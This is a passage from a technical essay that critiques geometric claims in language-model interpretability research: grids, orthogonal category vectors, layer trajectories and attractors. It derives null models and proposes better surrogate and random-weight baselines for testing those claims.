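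The model may not have formed the curve for this purpose, because smooth similarity between counts also produces waves, which the heads could have learned to use. Researchers could test the mechanism directly by changing a head's shift by five characters and checking whether the line breaks move accordingly. To test whether the bend in the curve matters, they could replace the activation for 50 characters with the midpoint of the straight line between the averages for 40 and 60. If the model still breaks lines as it does at 50, that part of the bend is unnecessary. If the line breaks change, the cause could be leaving the curve or any change of that size. A second replacement, equally far from the average for 50 but in a direction unrelated to the count, would help distinguish these explanations.

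## Grids and right angles that random vectors also produce

Averaging random vectors can produce a clear shape, even when nothing in the data is smooth or ordered. Two results about language models depend on such averages. In one, words that a prompt places on an invented grid come to form a grid in the activations. In the other, the vector for a category such as "animal" is at right angles to the difference between its vector and that of a subcategory such as "mammal".

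### A grid of unrelated words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, including "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words from a random walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours. The model had to continue the walk, and they measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

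They averaged each word's activations over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens, using a batch of prompts so that every word appeared, and ran PCA on the 16 averages. As the prompt grew longer, the grid appeared in the first two components. Prompts made of neighbouring pairs from a ring produced a ring. When the ring consisted of the days of the week in scrambled order, the usual weekly circle stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new order, so it can do the task without the new shape dominating its activations.

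Park, Lee and colleagues explain the grid with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j,

which is low when neighbours have similar average activations h. They suggest that the model implicitly minimizes this energy as it reads. They proved that if the averages do so while keeping a set amount of spread in several directions, the principal components are the smoothest patterns on the graph. These are the eigenvectors of its Laplacian, the matrix that gave random walks their cosines. In the grid experiment, the first two components had cosines of 0.95 with these patterns. The energy also reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so they concluded that the model learns the structure first and can then predict valid steps.

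### Copying earlier steps

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token into the position after it. Induction heads then find what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, any token that followed the current one before is its neighbour, so the model can predict a valid next token without representing the layout of the graph.

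Park, Lee and colleagues considered and rejected copying as an explanation, but their copying baseline answers perfectly once a word has appeared once, or twice in another version. With 25 words, the first version reaches 87 percent after 50 tokens, whereas Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then faster. This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but a copying circuit that needs many examples could still produce Llama's curve. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) interprets its own copying curves more cautiously, as showing when copying becomes possible.

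The induction-circuit study switched off attention heads in the same model:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Without the induction heads, the grid remained but accuracy fell by more than half, so the grid isn't sufficient for the task. It is harder to tell whether the grid is necessary, because the previous-token heads that produce it also supply the information for copying.

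### How mixing with neighbours draws a grid

The study also proposes that previous-token heads create the grid as a by-product. These heads add some of the previous word's vector to each activation, and the previous word is always a neighbour. A long random walk reaches a word equally often from each of its neighbours, so the word's average activation is roughly its own vector plus the mean of its neighbours' vectors.

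To see what this does, start with 16 independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, scaled to length 1, and stack them as the rows of a matrix E. Let A be a 16 × 16 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/kᵢ in row i for each of word i's kᵢ neighbours. The mixed vectors are the rows of AE, and their Gram matrix is

(AE)(AE)ᵀ = A(EEᵀ)Aᵀ ≈ AAᵀ.

The approximation works because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Their inner products are typically about 0.016, so EEᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the approximation depends only on the graph. Two adjacent words in the middle of the grid now have an inner product of ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. Two middle words on a diagonal share two neighbours, which gives 2 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.125. Words more than two steps apart still have an inner product of about zero.

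Away from the edges, A averages in the same way everywhere, so it preserves waves, as in the Toeplitz argument for arches. It multiplies a wave with frequencies ω₁ across and ω₂ down by 1 + ½(cos ω₁ + cos ω₂), which is largest for slow waves. After centring, the first two eigenvalues of AAᵀ are both 3.23. One component runs from left to right:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
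| Row 1 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Row 2 | −0.63 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Row 3 | −0.63 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Row 4 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The other component is the same table rotated 90 degrees. Plotting one component against the other gives a grid with bulging sides. The top left corner is at (−0.50, 0.50), the word to its right is at (−0.25, 0.63), and the nearest middle word is at (−0.32, 0.32). Because the eigenvalues are equal, PCA may also return the grid rotated. Together the two components explain 37 percent of the variance, compared with 13 percent for unmixed vectors.

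In this example, the middle columns are about twice as far apart as the outer ones. Park, Lee and colleagues saw the same irregularity in Llama and attributed it to the walk visiting central words more often. Here every word counts once, so the irregularity can arise without differences in frequency.

The evidence for energy minimization doesn't distinguish it from mixing either. When the components in the example are rotated to align with the smoothest patterns on the grid, their cosine with those patterns is 0.99, higher than the 0.95 in Llama. Mixing also reduces the energy relative to the overall spread. The squared distance between any two words is about 2 before mixing. Afterwards it averages 1.33 between neighbours and 2.35 over all pairs.

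### Where the derivation departs from the model

A real attention head transforms what it copies. If the copied part pointed in a direction unrelated to the word's own vector, adjacent words would no longer become similar, but words two steps apart would, because they share neighbours. The first component would then separate the words like the two colours of a chessboard. The explanation therefore works only if the copied part resembles the original. Individual activations in Llama suggest that it does, since when "math" follows "plane", the activation tends to lie between the averages for the two words.

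Timing is a bigger problem, as the study acknowledges. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid appears only after many tokens. Collecting more occurrences can't explain the delay, because Park, Lee and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 tokens. Something else must build up with context, perhaps through repeated mixing across layers.

jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, also found that a word's place depends on its neighbours, and attributes this mainly to mixing. But the subspace containing the grid sometimes changed between walks even when the words and their layout stayed the same. One fixed round of mixing wouldn't predict that, except through chance differences in which neighbours came first.

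A regression could separate the two accounts by fitting each activation as the sum of a vector for the current word and a vector for the previous word. If the current-word vectors still formed a grid, the model would be doing more than mixing in the previous word. If a square grid is coloured like a chessboard, each step of the walk lands on the opposite colour, so the test works only among words on the same colour.

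Park, Lee and colleagues found that the first two components affect predictions. When they replaced the current word's coordinates on these components with another word's, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without the change and 16 percent with a random vector. Using three components raised the rate from 57 to 68 percent, although a flat grid needs only two. Each word has its own place in the plot, so the change may simply make later layers process the current word as the other word, whose successors an induction circuit can then retrieve. Two later components that separate the words without forming a grid would be a better control than a random vector.

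Tasks that copying can't solve are a stricter test of whether the model uses the grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gives models a random walk followed by examples of a rule that maps one position to another. The models encode the layout but struggle to use it. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), several words stand for each position, so exact word pairs recur less often and copying is harder. Mixing could still produce a grid, because words for the same position have the same possible predecessors.

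### Right angles between categories

The second result concerns weights instead of activations. A language model has an unembedding vector for every token, and the inner product of this vector with the final activation determines the token's probability. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied how these vectors represent categories. They reasoned that making a model more likely to mention an animal shouldn't change whether it prefers mammals to birds. If ℓ is the vector for a category, this implies that

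ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal).

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" whitens the token vectors of Gemma-2B so that the vocabulary as a whole has the same variance in every direction. It then estimates vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's is close to zero.

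In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with emotions, with categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and with random unembedding vectors. The plots looked much the same. They concluded that whitening and high dimensionality make the result trivial.

### Why nested averages are orthogonal

High dimensionality is only part of the reason. Suppose a parent category has N words with orthogonal vectors of squared length q, and a child category contains n of those words. Let p be the mean of the parent's vectors and c the mean of the child's. Only shared words contribute to their inner product, so

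p · c = n × q/(Nn) = q/N, and p · p = N × q/N² = q/N.

The two are equal, so p · (c − p) = 0. This holds for any words, as long as the child's words are also in the parent and have the same average squared length.

For three orthogonal words of length 1, the parent mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the child is the first word alone, the step from parent to child is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its inner product with the parent mean is zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives a similar example but writes the category vector as a sum, (1, 1, 1). The step is then (0, −1, −1) and its inner product with the category vector is −2, so the argument requires the category vector to be a mean.

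Park, Choe and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis rather than plain means. They multiplied the category's mean by an inverse covariance matrix to find a direction along which the category's words have similar values. They had fewer words than the model's 2,048 dimensions, so they had to shrink the estimated covariance towards a multiple of the identity. For random whitened vectors, the result is close to the mean, so the derivation fits the shuffled data well. It is less exact for real categories, whose words vary more in some directions than in others.

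### Breaking the nesting

In reply, Kiho Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines and pointed to new ones. Park also noted that the critics had plotted emotions without estimating a vector for joy. With vectors for both joy and sadness estimated, the cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle. The plot was therefore not a counterexample, but the criticism based on nested random categories still holds.

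One new baseline replaced each parent with a random category, which gave cosines far from zero. Park, Choe and colleagues took this as evidence that high dimensionality doesn't explain the right angles, but random vectors also give cosines far from zero under this baseline. If the two categories share no words, p · (c − p) is −q/N, and for categories of equal size the cosine is −0.71. The baseline therefore shows that the right angles depend on the child category being nested in its parent, but it doesn't show that they depend on what the words mean.

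Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words is more informative, because it keeps the categories nested but removes the words' meaning. The right angles remained after the shuffle, as the derivation predicts. Park, Choe and colleagues then estimated each category from a separate random sample of 70 percent of its words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, but the shuffled ones did not.

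The size of the shuffled effect also follows from the derivation. The two samples now share 49 percent of the child's words, so p · c is still q/N on average, but p · p rises to q/(0.7N). For a child with 40 percent of the parent's words, this gives a cosine of −0.21. Park, Choe and colleagues consider a cosine of −0.2 far from trivial in so many dimensions.

The split rules out nesting of unrelated words, but related words can partly restore the nesting. The word lists include plurals and capitalized forms, so "dog" may be in one sample and "Dogs" in the other. If every word had four forms with identical vectors, the expected cosine would change from −0.21 to −0.07 even if different animals had no similarity. Keeping all forms of a word together, both when shuffling and when splitting, would rule out this explanation.

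Four other results also need a comparison with random word sets:

| Result | Expected from random word sets | Real vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of parent and child | Cosine of √(n/N) | Also similar |
| Similarity of sibling categories | About zero | Clearly positive |
| Held-out words, projected on their category's vector | About 0 | About 1 |
| Category vectors form the corners of a simplex | Yes | Yes |

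The siblings and the held-out words are good evidence that words in a category share a component, although word forms could inflate the held-out result too. The simplex, a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, is weak evidence because almost any few vectors in a high-dimensional space form one. Its size is more informative, because the mean of N unrelated vectors has length √(q/N) and a shared component makes it longer. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language* reports that the same analysis with random Gemma tokens also produced simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals.

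Park, Choe and colleagues also report that adding the vector from plant to animal raises the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 but changes the log-odds of mammal words over reptile words by only −0.06. They calculated these figures from inner products with vectors fitted to the full word lists. Random word lists would also give a positive change for the first pair and a change near zero for the second, so this result needs the same shuffled baseline.

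A better null model for the surviving right angles would build each word's vector from random parts. The vector for a mammal, for example, would combine a part shared by all animals, a part shared by all mammals and a part specific to that word. These vectors would pass the split test, because independent random parts are nearly orthogonal. They would also have the hierarchical structure that Park, Choe and colleagues describe. The right angles would then be real, but the parts that related words share would be enough to explain them.

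Word co-occurrence could supply those shared components, as it does for months. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) starts by observing that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often. For example, two pairs of words might have a similarity of 0.5 within each pair and 0.2 between pairs. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the pairs, then has an eigenvalue of 1.1, while patterns that separate the words within a pair have an eigenvalue of 0.5. PCA therefore separates broad categories first and finer ones later. The study found this order in word embeddings and in Gemma, and argues that the hierarchy doesn't require exactly orthogonal directions.

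## Paths and attractors across layers and tokens

A transformer computes its activations layer by layer and token by token. Several papers treat the activations, in that order, as a path and describe it as smooth, rotating, converging or drawn to an attractor. Paths across layers and paths across tokens need different null models, because activations are similar by construction between neighbouring layers but not necessarily between neighbouring tokens.

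### Why neighbouring layers are similar

Each transformer layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward network. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), both blocks update the activation in the same way,

x ← x + f(x),

where f(x) is the block's output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The state after a block therefore contains the whole state before it.

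If the blocks' outputs have equal length and unrelated directions, the cosine between the state after l additions and the next state is √(l/(l + 1)). This is 0.71 after the first addition, 0.91 after the fifth and 0.98 after the thirtieth. Unrelated blocks would therefore still produce similar neighbouring states, and the similarity would rise with depth.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, reported both patterns in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream before each of the model's 64 blocks, at the last token of 1,000 texts. For most units (single numbers in the activation), the correlation between successive states began above 0.8 and increased through the layers. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, which carries every unit's value forward whatever the axes mean, but they found this continuity unexpected because the stream has no preferred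 set of axes.

If the outputs are unrelated, their running sum is a random walk. In high dimensions, a random walk of 32 states with independent steps of equal size forms an arch when plotted on its first two principal components, which hold 61 percent and 15 percent of the variance.

### What a layer shuffle removes

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 and made four claims about the paths:

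- Prompts from the same category, such as animals, converge in the middle and late layers, which resembles an attractor.
- Paths for reasoning prompts turn by 0.71 to 0.83 radians per layer, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for small changes of wording.
- The two meanings of a word such as "bank" end up about five times as far apart as they began.
- The similarity of adjacent layers goes through three phases.

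They report that all four effects survived these controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Random category labels | Convergence index of about zero |
| Untrained model | Adjacent layers have a similarity above 0.92 throughout, and curvature hardly differs between kinds of prompt |
| Shuffled layer order | No steady rise in convergence or in the separation of meanings |
| PCA and two other projections | Similar plots |

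The last control applies only to the plots, since every reported number comes from the full activations. The layer shuffle is also a weaker control than it looks, because the convergence index compares prompts within one layer at a time. Shuffling the layers only reorders the same values, which would remove any steady rise, whatever its cause.

Shuffling the order of activations gives the same average turning angle whatever the data. Any three activations form a triangle, and the path's turning angle at the middle one is 180 degrees minus the triangle's angle there. The angles of a triangle average 60 degrees, so the turning angle in a random order averages 120 degrees, or 2.09 radians. A high-dimensional random walk turns by about 90 degrees, and shuffling a walk of 32 states makes it about three times as long. Because a layer shuffle destroys smoothness along with any other order, every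 smooth path is straighter and shorter than its shuffled version, even if no computation has organized it.

The untrained model is a more informative control. Its adjacent layers are more alike than those of the trained GPT-2, where the similarity ranges from 0.35 to 0.85, so the architecture alone produces the smoothness and training reduces it. The phases and the differences in curvature do depend on training. However, some of the difference in curvature between reasoning and wording could come from averaging, because Pandey and colleagues took the activation at the word itself for single-word concepts but averaged over tokens for longer prompts.

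The comparison with random labels shows that activations reflect the categories, but not that they converge. The index is the average distance between categories minus the average distance within them. If the distance within a category stays at 0.8 while the distance between categories grows from 0.8 to 1.3, the index rises from 0 to 0.5 even though the animals are, on average, no closer together. Evidence for convergence should therefore include the distance within categories as a separate measurement. The figure showing the separation of ambiguous words is not evidence about real models because, according to its caption, the 6.5-fold ratio comes from "mock data".

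### Ten rotations from a random walk

Fernando and Guitchounts also used a layer shuffle. They plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change across layers and counted the path's rotations. The average was 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero after shuffling. They said the paths resembled unstable periodic orbits.

Almost any fluctuating signal rotates in this kind of plot. The point moves right when the activation's rate of change is positive and left when it is negative, so the path tends to go clockwise.

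For a random walk, the expected number of rotations has a simple formula. Let the steps be independent Gaussian numbers εₗ, and let the rate of change at a layer be half the difference between the next activation and the previous one. The vector from one plotted point to the next is then

(εₗ₊₁, ½(εₗ₊₂ − εₗ)).

Multiplying the second coordinate by √2 gives both coordinates the same variance and hardly changes the total number of rotations. Each vector then has a correlation of 1/√2 with the previous vector turned clockwise by 90 degrees. For Gaussian vectors related in this way, the average turn is 90/√2, or 63.6 degrees. A path through 64 states has 62 turns, which add up to 62 × 63.6/360 = 10.96 rotations.

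The measured average is within 2 percent of this, so the rotations are not evidence of periodic orbits. If each activation keeps its rate of change when it moves, the shuffles average zero for any data, because every order of the points is as likely as its reverse, which rotates in the opposite direction.

### Paths over tokens

Each token has its own running sum, so addition doesn't link one token's final state to the next token's. Successive states can be almost independent, which changes the statistics of the path. Directness in this table is the distance from the first point to the last, divided by the length of the path.

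| Path with N steps | Average cosine between successive steps | Directness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 |
| High-dimensional random walk | 0 | About 1/√N |
| Independent points | −0.5 | About 1/N |

*The Geometry of Thought* measured an average cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps in law, science, code and mathematics, in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It calls this a universal oscillatory signature and suggests that attention and feed-forward layers drive reasoning in opposite directions. But unrelated points give a value near −0.5, because the step into a point and the step out of it contain that point with opposite signs. If each activation has a correlation of ρ with the previous one and ρ² with the one before that, the cosine is −(1 − ρ)/2, so a correlation of 0.2 gives −0.4. Weak correlation between successive tokens would also make the value similar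 across subjects and model sizes. The path has one point per token, all from the final layer, so it doesn't show any alternation between attention and feed-forward layers.

The length of an answer affects directness. Quadrupling the length of a random walk halves its directness, and quadrupling the number of independent points cuts it to a quarter. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) showed in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that this effect can be misleading. They compared six models trained to reason with ordinary versions of similar models on 500 problems in each of three domains. On harder programming problems, the reasoning models wrote longer answers and their paths were less direct, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. After they removed the part of directness predicted by a regression on the logarithm of length, the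 correlation was +0.41, compared with −0.04 for the ordinary models.

The reversal is good evidence that uncorrected directness mostly reflects length. The positive correlation that remains after correction is less secure. In mathematics the corrected medians were +0.05 for the reasoning models and −0.11 for the ordinary ones, and in logic problems the two groups hardly differed. The correction also assumes a particular curve relating directness to length. A log-log fit is the natural choice, because it turns both 1/√N and 1/N into straight lines, but Gjølbye and colleagues found it less stable than their main correction. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming persisted under all four corrections they tried.

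### A shuffle that changes nothing

In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied similar paths in four families of models. They reported that the activations during an answer collapse onto low-dimensional surfaces, often with fewer than ten dimensions. In one control, they shuffled the tokens within each path and recalculated the dimension and the information volume.

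Neither statistic depends on order. The estimate of dimension uses the distances between each activation and its 20 nearest neighbours, which stay the same when the activations change places in the list. The information volume is

V = ½ log det(I + (d/T) Σ zₜzₜᵀ),

where zₜ is the activation at token t minus the path's mean, T is the number of tokens and d is the number of dimensions in an activation. The sum has the same value in any order. Shuffling the recorded activations must therefore return exactly the original results.

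Yet Ma and colleagues state that their controls did not reproduce the compact surfaces. That can't be right for this shuffle as they describe it. It would also be a strange result for the control that shortened the answers to check that length wasn't responsible, because if the surfaces disappeared in shorter answers, length would matter. Only the remaining control, which replaced the questions with weakly structured prompts, could support the claim by failing to reproduce the surfaces.

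A better surrogate would be Gaussian points with the same covariance and number of tokens. Their information volume would be roughly the same, because V depends only on the covariance. Comparing the activations with these points would test whether the covariance and number of tokens are enough to explain the low dimension.

The information volume also grows with model width. Doubling the width d adds about 0.35 for every direction with substantial variance. Larger models are usually wider and score better on benchmarks, so width alone might explain much of the reported correlation of above 0.9 between benchmark results and a score that includes V. Width would be an easy baseline to add.

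### What an attractor claim needs

Similar inputs can produce similar paths, so observing similar paths isn't enough to establish an attractor. A claim that an attractor exists is about whether activity returns to it after a disturbance. Neuroscientists have tested one such claim directly in mice.

In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the hypothalamus that are active during aggression. A line attractor is a continuous row of states, each of which persists once the system reaches it. The researchers recorded the neurons while a mouse with its head held still watched other mice fight, and fitted a model with a slow dimension along the proposed line and a fast dimension across it. After removing the other mice, they used light to activate five neurons at a time.

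Activating neurons that contribute to the slow dimension moved the activity along the line. After each pulse, the activity fell back a little but stayed above its previous level, and the effects of successive pulses added up until about the third. Activating neurons from the fast dimension pushed the activity off the line, but it then returned to roughly where it had been.

A system with a single resting state could also produce these results if activity decayed towards that state slowly in one dimension and quickly in the other. Vinograd and colleagues therefore moved the activity along the line, then pushed it off the line. It returned to its new position on the line rather than to the original baseline. Activating randomly chosen neurons did not move the activity in either dimension. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* similarly found that, from several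 positions, activity returned to the nearest point on another proposed line.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has different weights and adds something new, so an attractor has to mean that disturbed paths rejoin the undisturbed one, not that a state stays fixed. Fernando and Guitchounts tested this with a single prompt. They replaced the activation with points from a grid on the first two principal components and followed the path through the next 12 blocks. The path came back close to the undisturbed one after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after changes at layers 0 and 31.

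The study compared the disturbed paths only with the undisturbed path, so it is unclear how much they would return toward it without an attractor. The starting points on the grid also differed in only two dimensions. They all had the same average values in the other 4,094, so later blocks received largely the same information from each.

### How disturbances fade without an attractor

The growth of the residual stream can make a disturbance look as if it has faded. A state of length 10 and a copy with a disturbance of length 10 added at right angles have a cosine of 0.71. If later blocks lengthen the original state to 40 and leave the disturbance unchanged, the cosine rises to 0.97, although the two states are still 10 apart.

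*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports such a recovery, with the cosine returning towards 1 over later layers. It also reports that the disturbance's component along its original direction decayed exponentially. Growth of the stream can't explain that decay, but the disturbance may have moved into other directions, so we also need the total distance.

Angles have the same weakness. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) rotated one component of the residual stream by just over 100 degrees in an early layer. In seven models without mixture-of-experts layers, the component was within 2 degrees of its original direction by the penultimate layer. If later blocks simply added 50 times the component's length in the original direction, the angle would fall to about 1 degree. Interpreting the result therefore requires the component's length as well as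 its angle.

Normalization layers can also make a disturbed activation appear to return to its path. They rescale the activation before each block, so a disturbance that only makes it longer hardly changes what the block receives. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that the residual stream still carries the disturbance forward. Averaging over prompts can also hide a disturbance. If 100 prompts deviate in independent directions, the average path deviates only a tenth as much.

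A test could control for this with a reference run in which every later block adds exactly what it added without the disturbance. The distance between the disturbed and undisturbed paths then stays constant, and the angle between them changes only because the states grow. The disturbed path counts as returning only if its distance from the undisturbed path shrinks compared with this reference. The disturbances should be at right angles to the state, so that normalization alone doesn't remove them, and should point in many directions. Researchers should also repeat the test from several points and on single prompts.

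The size of the disturbance matters most. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) disturbed LLaMA-2-7B at different layers. The model absorbed disturbances of relative size 0.01 in the middle and late layers, but disturbances of size 0.0001 in the same direction grew with depth wherever they began. An attractor must pull back small disturbances, so this growth is evidence against an attractor in the tested direction. The study attributes the absorption of large disturbances to normalization, attention and saturating activation functions.

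### A negative result with a positive control

*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) tested a different attractor claim, that layers move activations towards regions where many activations already lie. For each of 25,268 vocabulary tokens, Quemy averaged the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, just before that token appeared. The movement from one layer to the next was partly towards higher density for 48 percent of tokens. The figure was 49 percent when Quemy paired each movement with another token's density direction.

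Quemy checked that the method can detect such movement by applying it to artificial processes that do drift towards dense regions, including an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The method detected movement in the right direction for every point.

A shift common to all tokens made up a median of 76 percent of the squared step length in the model. Adding such a shift to the artificial process lowered its average alignment with the density direction from 0.90 to 0.42. Removing the common shift restored the alignment in the artificial process but revealed none in the model. The model's paths therefore don't head for dense regions, although they could still rejoin one another after a disturbance.

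### Building a matched-step null

A better null for layer paths keeps their smoothness. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, came close to this by generating 1,000 artificial paths for each word's path, with the real step lengths but random directions. In the large version of the language model BERT, 633 of 2,300 turning angles were below 80 or above 100 degrees, while the artificial paths had no angles in those ranges.

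No random angles fell outside the range because the space has so many dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. With BERT's 1,024 dimensions, that is only 0.03, and an angle of 80 degrees is more than five standard deviations from a right angle. Real steps favour some directions over others, so they effectively use fewer dimensions. If they used 30, about a third of random angles would fall outside the range. Di Sipio and colleagues propose that attention curves the space, but the comparison therefore doesn't show this.

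The real paths were also about ten times as long as the distance between their ends, compared with 4.7 times for the artificial ones. For a random walk of 24 equal steps, the ratio is √24, or about 4.9. BERT rescales the running sum after every block, which keeps the states from moving as far from their starting point as a random walk would. This could raise the ratio even if meaning doesn't curve the paths.

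A null that matches the steps more closely can be built as follows:

1. Subtract each state from the next to get the steps. At each layer, set aside the average step over all paths.
2. Record the length rₗ of each remaining step and the average cosine c(h) between steps h layers apart, over all layers and paths.
3. Make a matrix C with c(|i − j|) in row i and column j. Set any negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale the diagonal to 1.
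4. Draw a random Gaussian vector for each step, using the covariance of the real steps, and scale the vectors to an average squared length of 1. Stack them as the rows of Z.
5. Calculate C^(1/2)Z, where C^(1/2) is the matrix whose square is C. This gives the random steps the correlations in C.
6. Rescale row l to length rₗ, restore the average step, and add up the steps from the real starting point.

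The rescaling in step 6 changes the correlations slightly, so the analyst should measure them again in the finished surrogates. If the claim is about the average path, the average steps have to stay in the randomized part, because otherwise every surrogate would contain the path being tested.

Averaging the inner products between a path's steps, over pairs with the same separation, keeps the path's typical smoothness and removes any bend specific to one layer. Keeping every inner product would fix the path's centred Gram matrix, so every surrogate would have the same PCA plot as the original path.

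Suppose a path has 32 states and steps of equal length, and the correlation between steps is 0.5 for neighbours and halves with each further layer. In high dimensions, the first two principal components then explain about 68 and 16 percent of the variance. These shares are higher than a plain random walk's, but a real path that had them would be typical of the matched null.

Correlations between distant layers matter too. Quemy simulated token paths using a fitted rule plus independent noise at every layer, and by the middle of the network the simulated tokens were only 0.53 times as spread out as the real ones. When each simulated token instead received one real token's whole sequence of deviations from the rule, the spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real spread in every layer but the last. A null model that kept only the correlation between neighbouring steps could also underestimate the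 spread.

Claims about the rule governing a path's steps need their own surrogate. Quemy projected activations onto 16 principal components and found that a quadratic rule predicted the steps better than a linear one at all 12 transitions between layers. The quadratic rule also predicted better at all 12 transitions in surrogate data whose steps followed a linear rule in the full 768 dimensions, and its advantage was 88 percent as large as in the real data. Most of the apparent nonlinearity therefore came from projecting an irregularly shaped cloud of activations onto too few dimensions.

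The matched-step null also works for tokens if c(h) comes from successive tokens and each surrogate has as many steps as the real answer. Researchers could then compare each answer's directness with that of its own surrogates, without choosing a curve that relates directness to length.

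## Structure found in networks with random weights

The surrogates described so far replace a network's activations with artificial ones. A researcher can instead randomize the network's weights, run the same texts through it and repeat the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of test and takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the photographs' emotional content. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

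### Sentiment in a random BERT

The paper's own example uses the language model BERT with random weights. For 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, the paper averages each sentence's activations over its tokens, runs PCA in each layer and correlates every component with whether the sentence is positive or negative. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05, although the network has not been trained.

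A correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough for p < 0.05. If a researcher tests 20 components in each of 12 layers, about 12 of the 240 correlations will pass by chance. Bonferroni's correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, which raises the required correlation to about 0.21. The paper leaves out the correction to show what an uncorrected analysis would return.

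In the same example, a simple probe also predicts sentiment with some accuracy. Correcting for the number of tests is unlikely to remove this result, because the activations contain information about sentiment. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence roughly records which words are in it, and the probe can learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

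### Probes compared with 100 random networks

To detect this error, the paper uses random networks in place of surrogate datasets and calculates the p-value in the usual way. It applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each.

| Target of the probe | Model and data | Weights randomized | Layers above the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 sentences | All | None |
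| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | All | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude | Pythia-160M, place names | All except embeddings | Final layers |

In the sentiment test, every layer of the pretrained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks at the 5 percent level. This means that in each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the pretrained one. The pretrained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so the result doesn't show that training contributed nothing.

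For parts of speech, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers exceeded the null. Even there, the gain over the null was much smaller than the gain over always guessing the most common tag. Parts of speech can still be decoded from the other layers, because many words almost always have the same one and a probe can infer it from the word's identity. The paper therefore treats the gain over the random networks as the quantity of interest.

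The third test repeated an earlier experiment on whether language models contain a map of the world. A linear probe on the embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already predicted coordinates with an R² of about 0.45. After the embeddings passed through random layers, the R² was about 0.38. The R² from the pretrained model's final layers exceeded this random-layer null by about 25 standard deviations.

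That number overstates what the layers add. Since R² can't exceed 1, the gap is at most 0.62 and one standard deviation is at most about 0.025. A network that passed its embeddings on unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45, nearly three standard deviations or more above the null. Random layers damage the map, so a trained network can score higher than they do just by preserving it. The gain over the raw embeddings better measures what the layers contribute.

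### Choosing what to randomize

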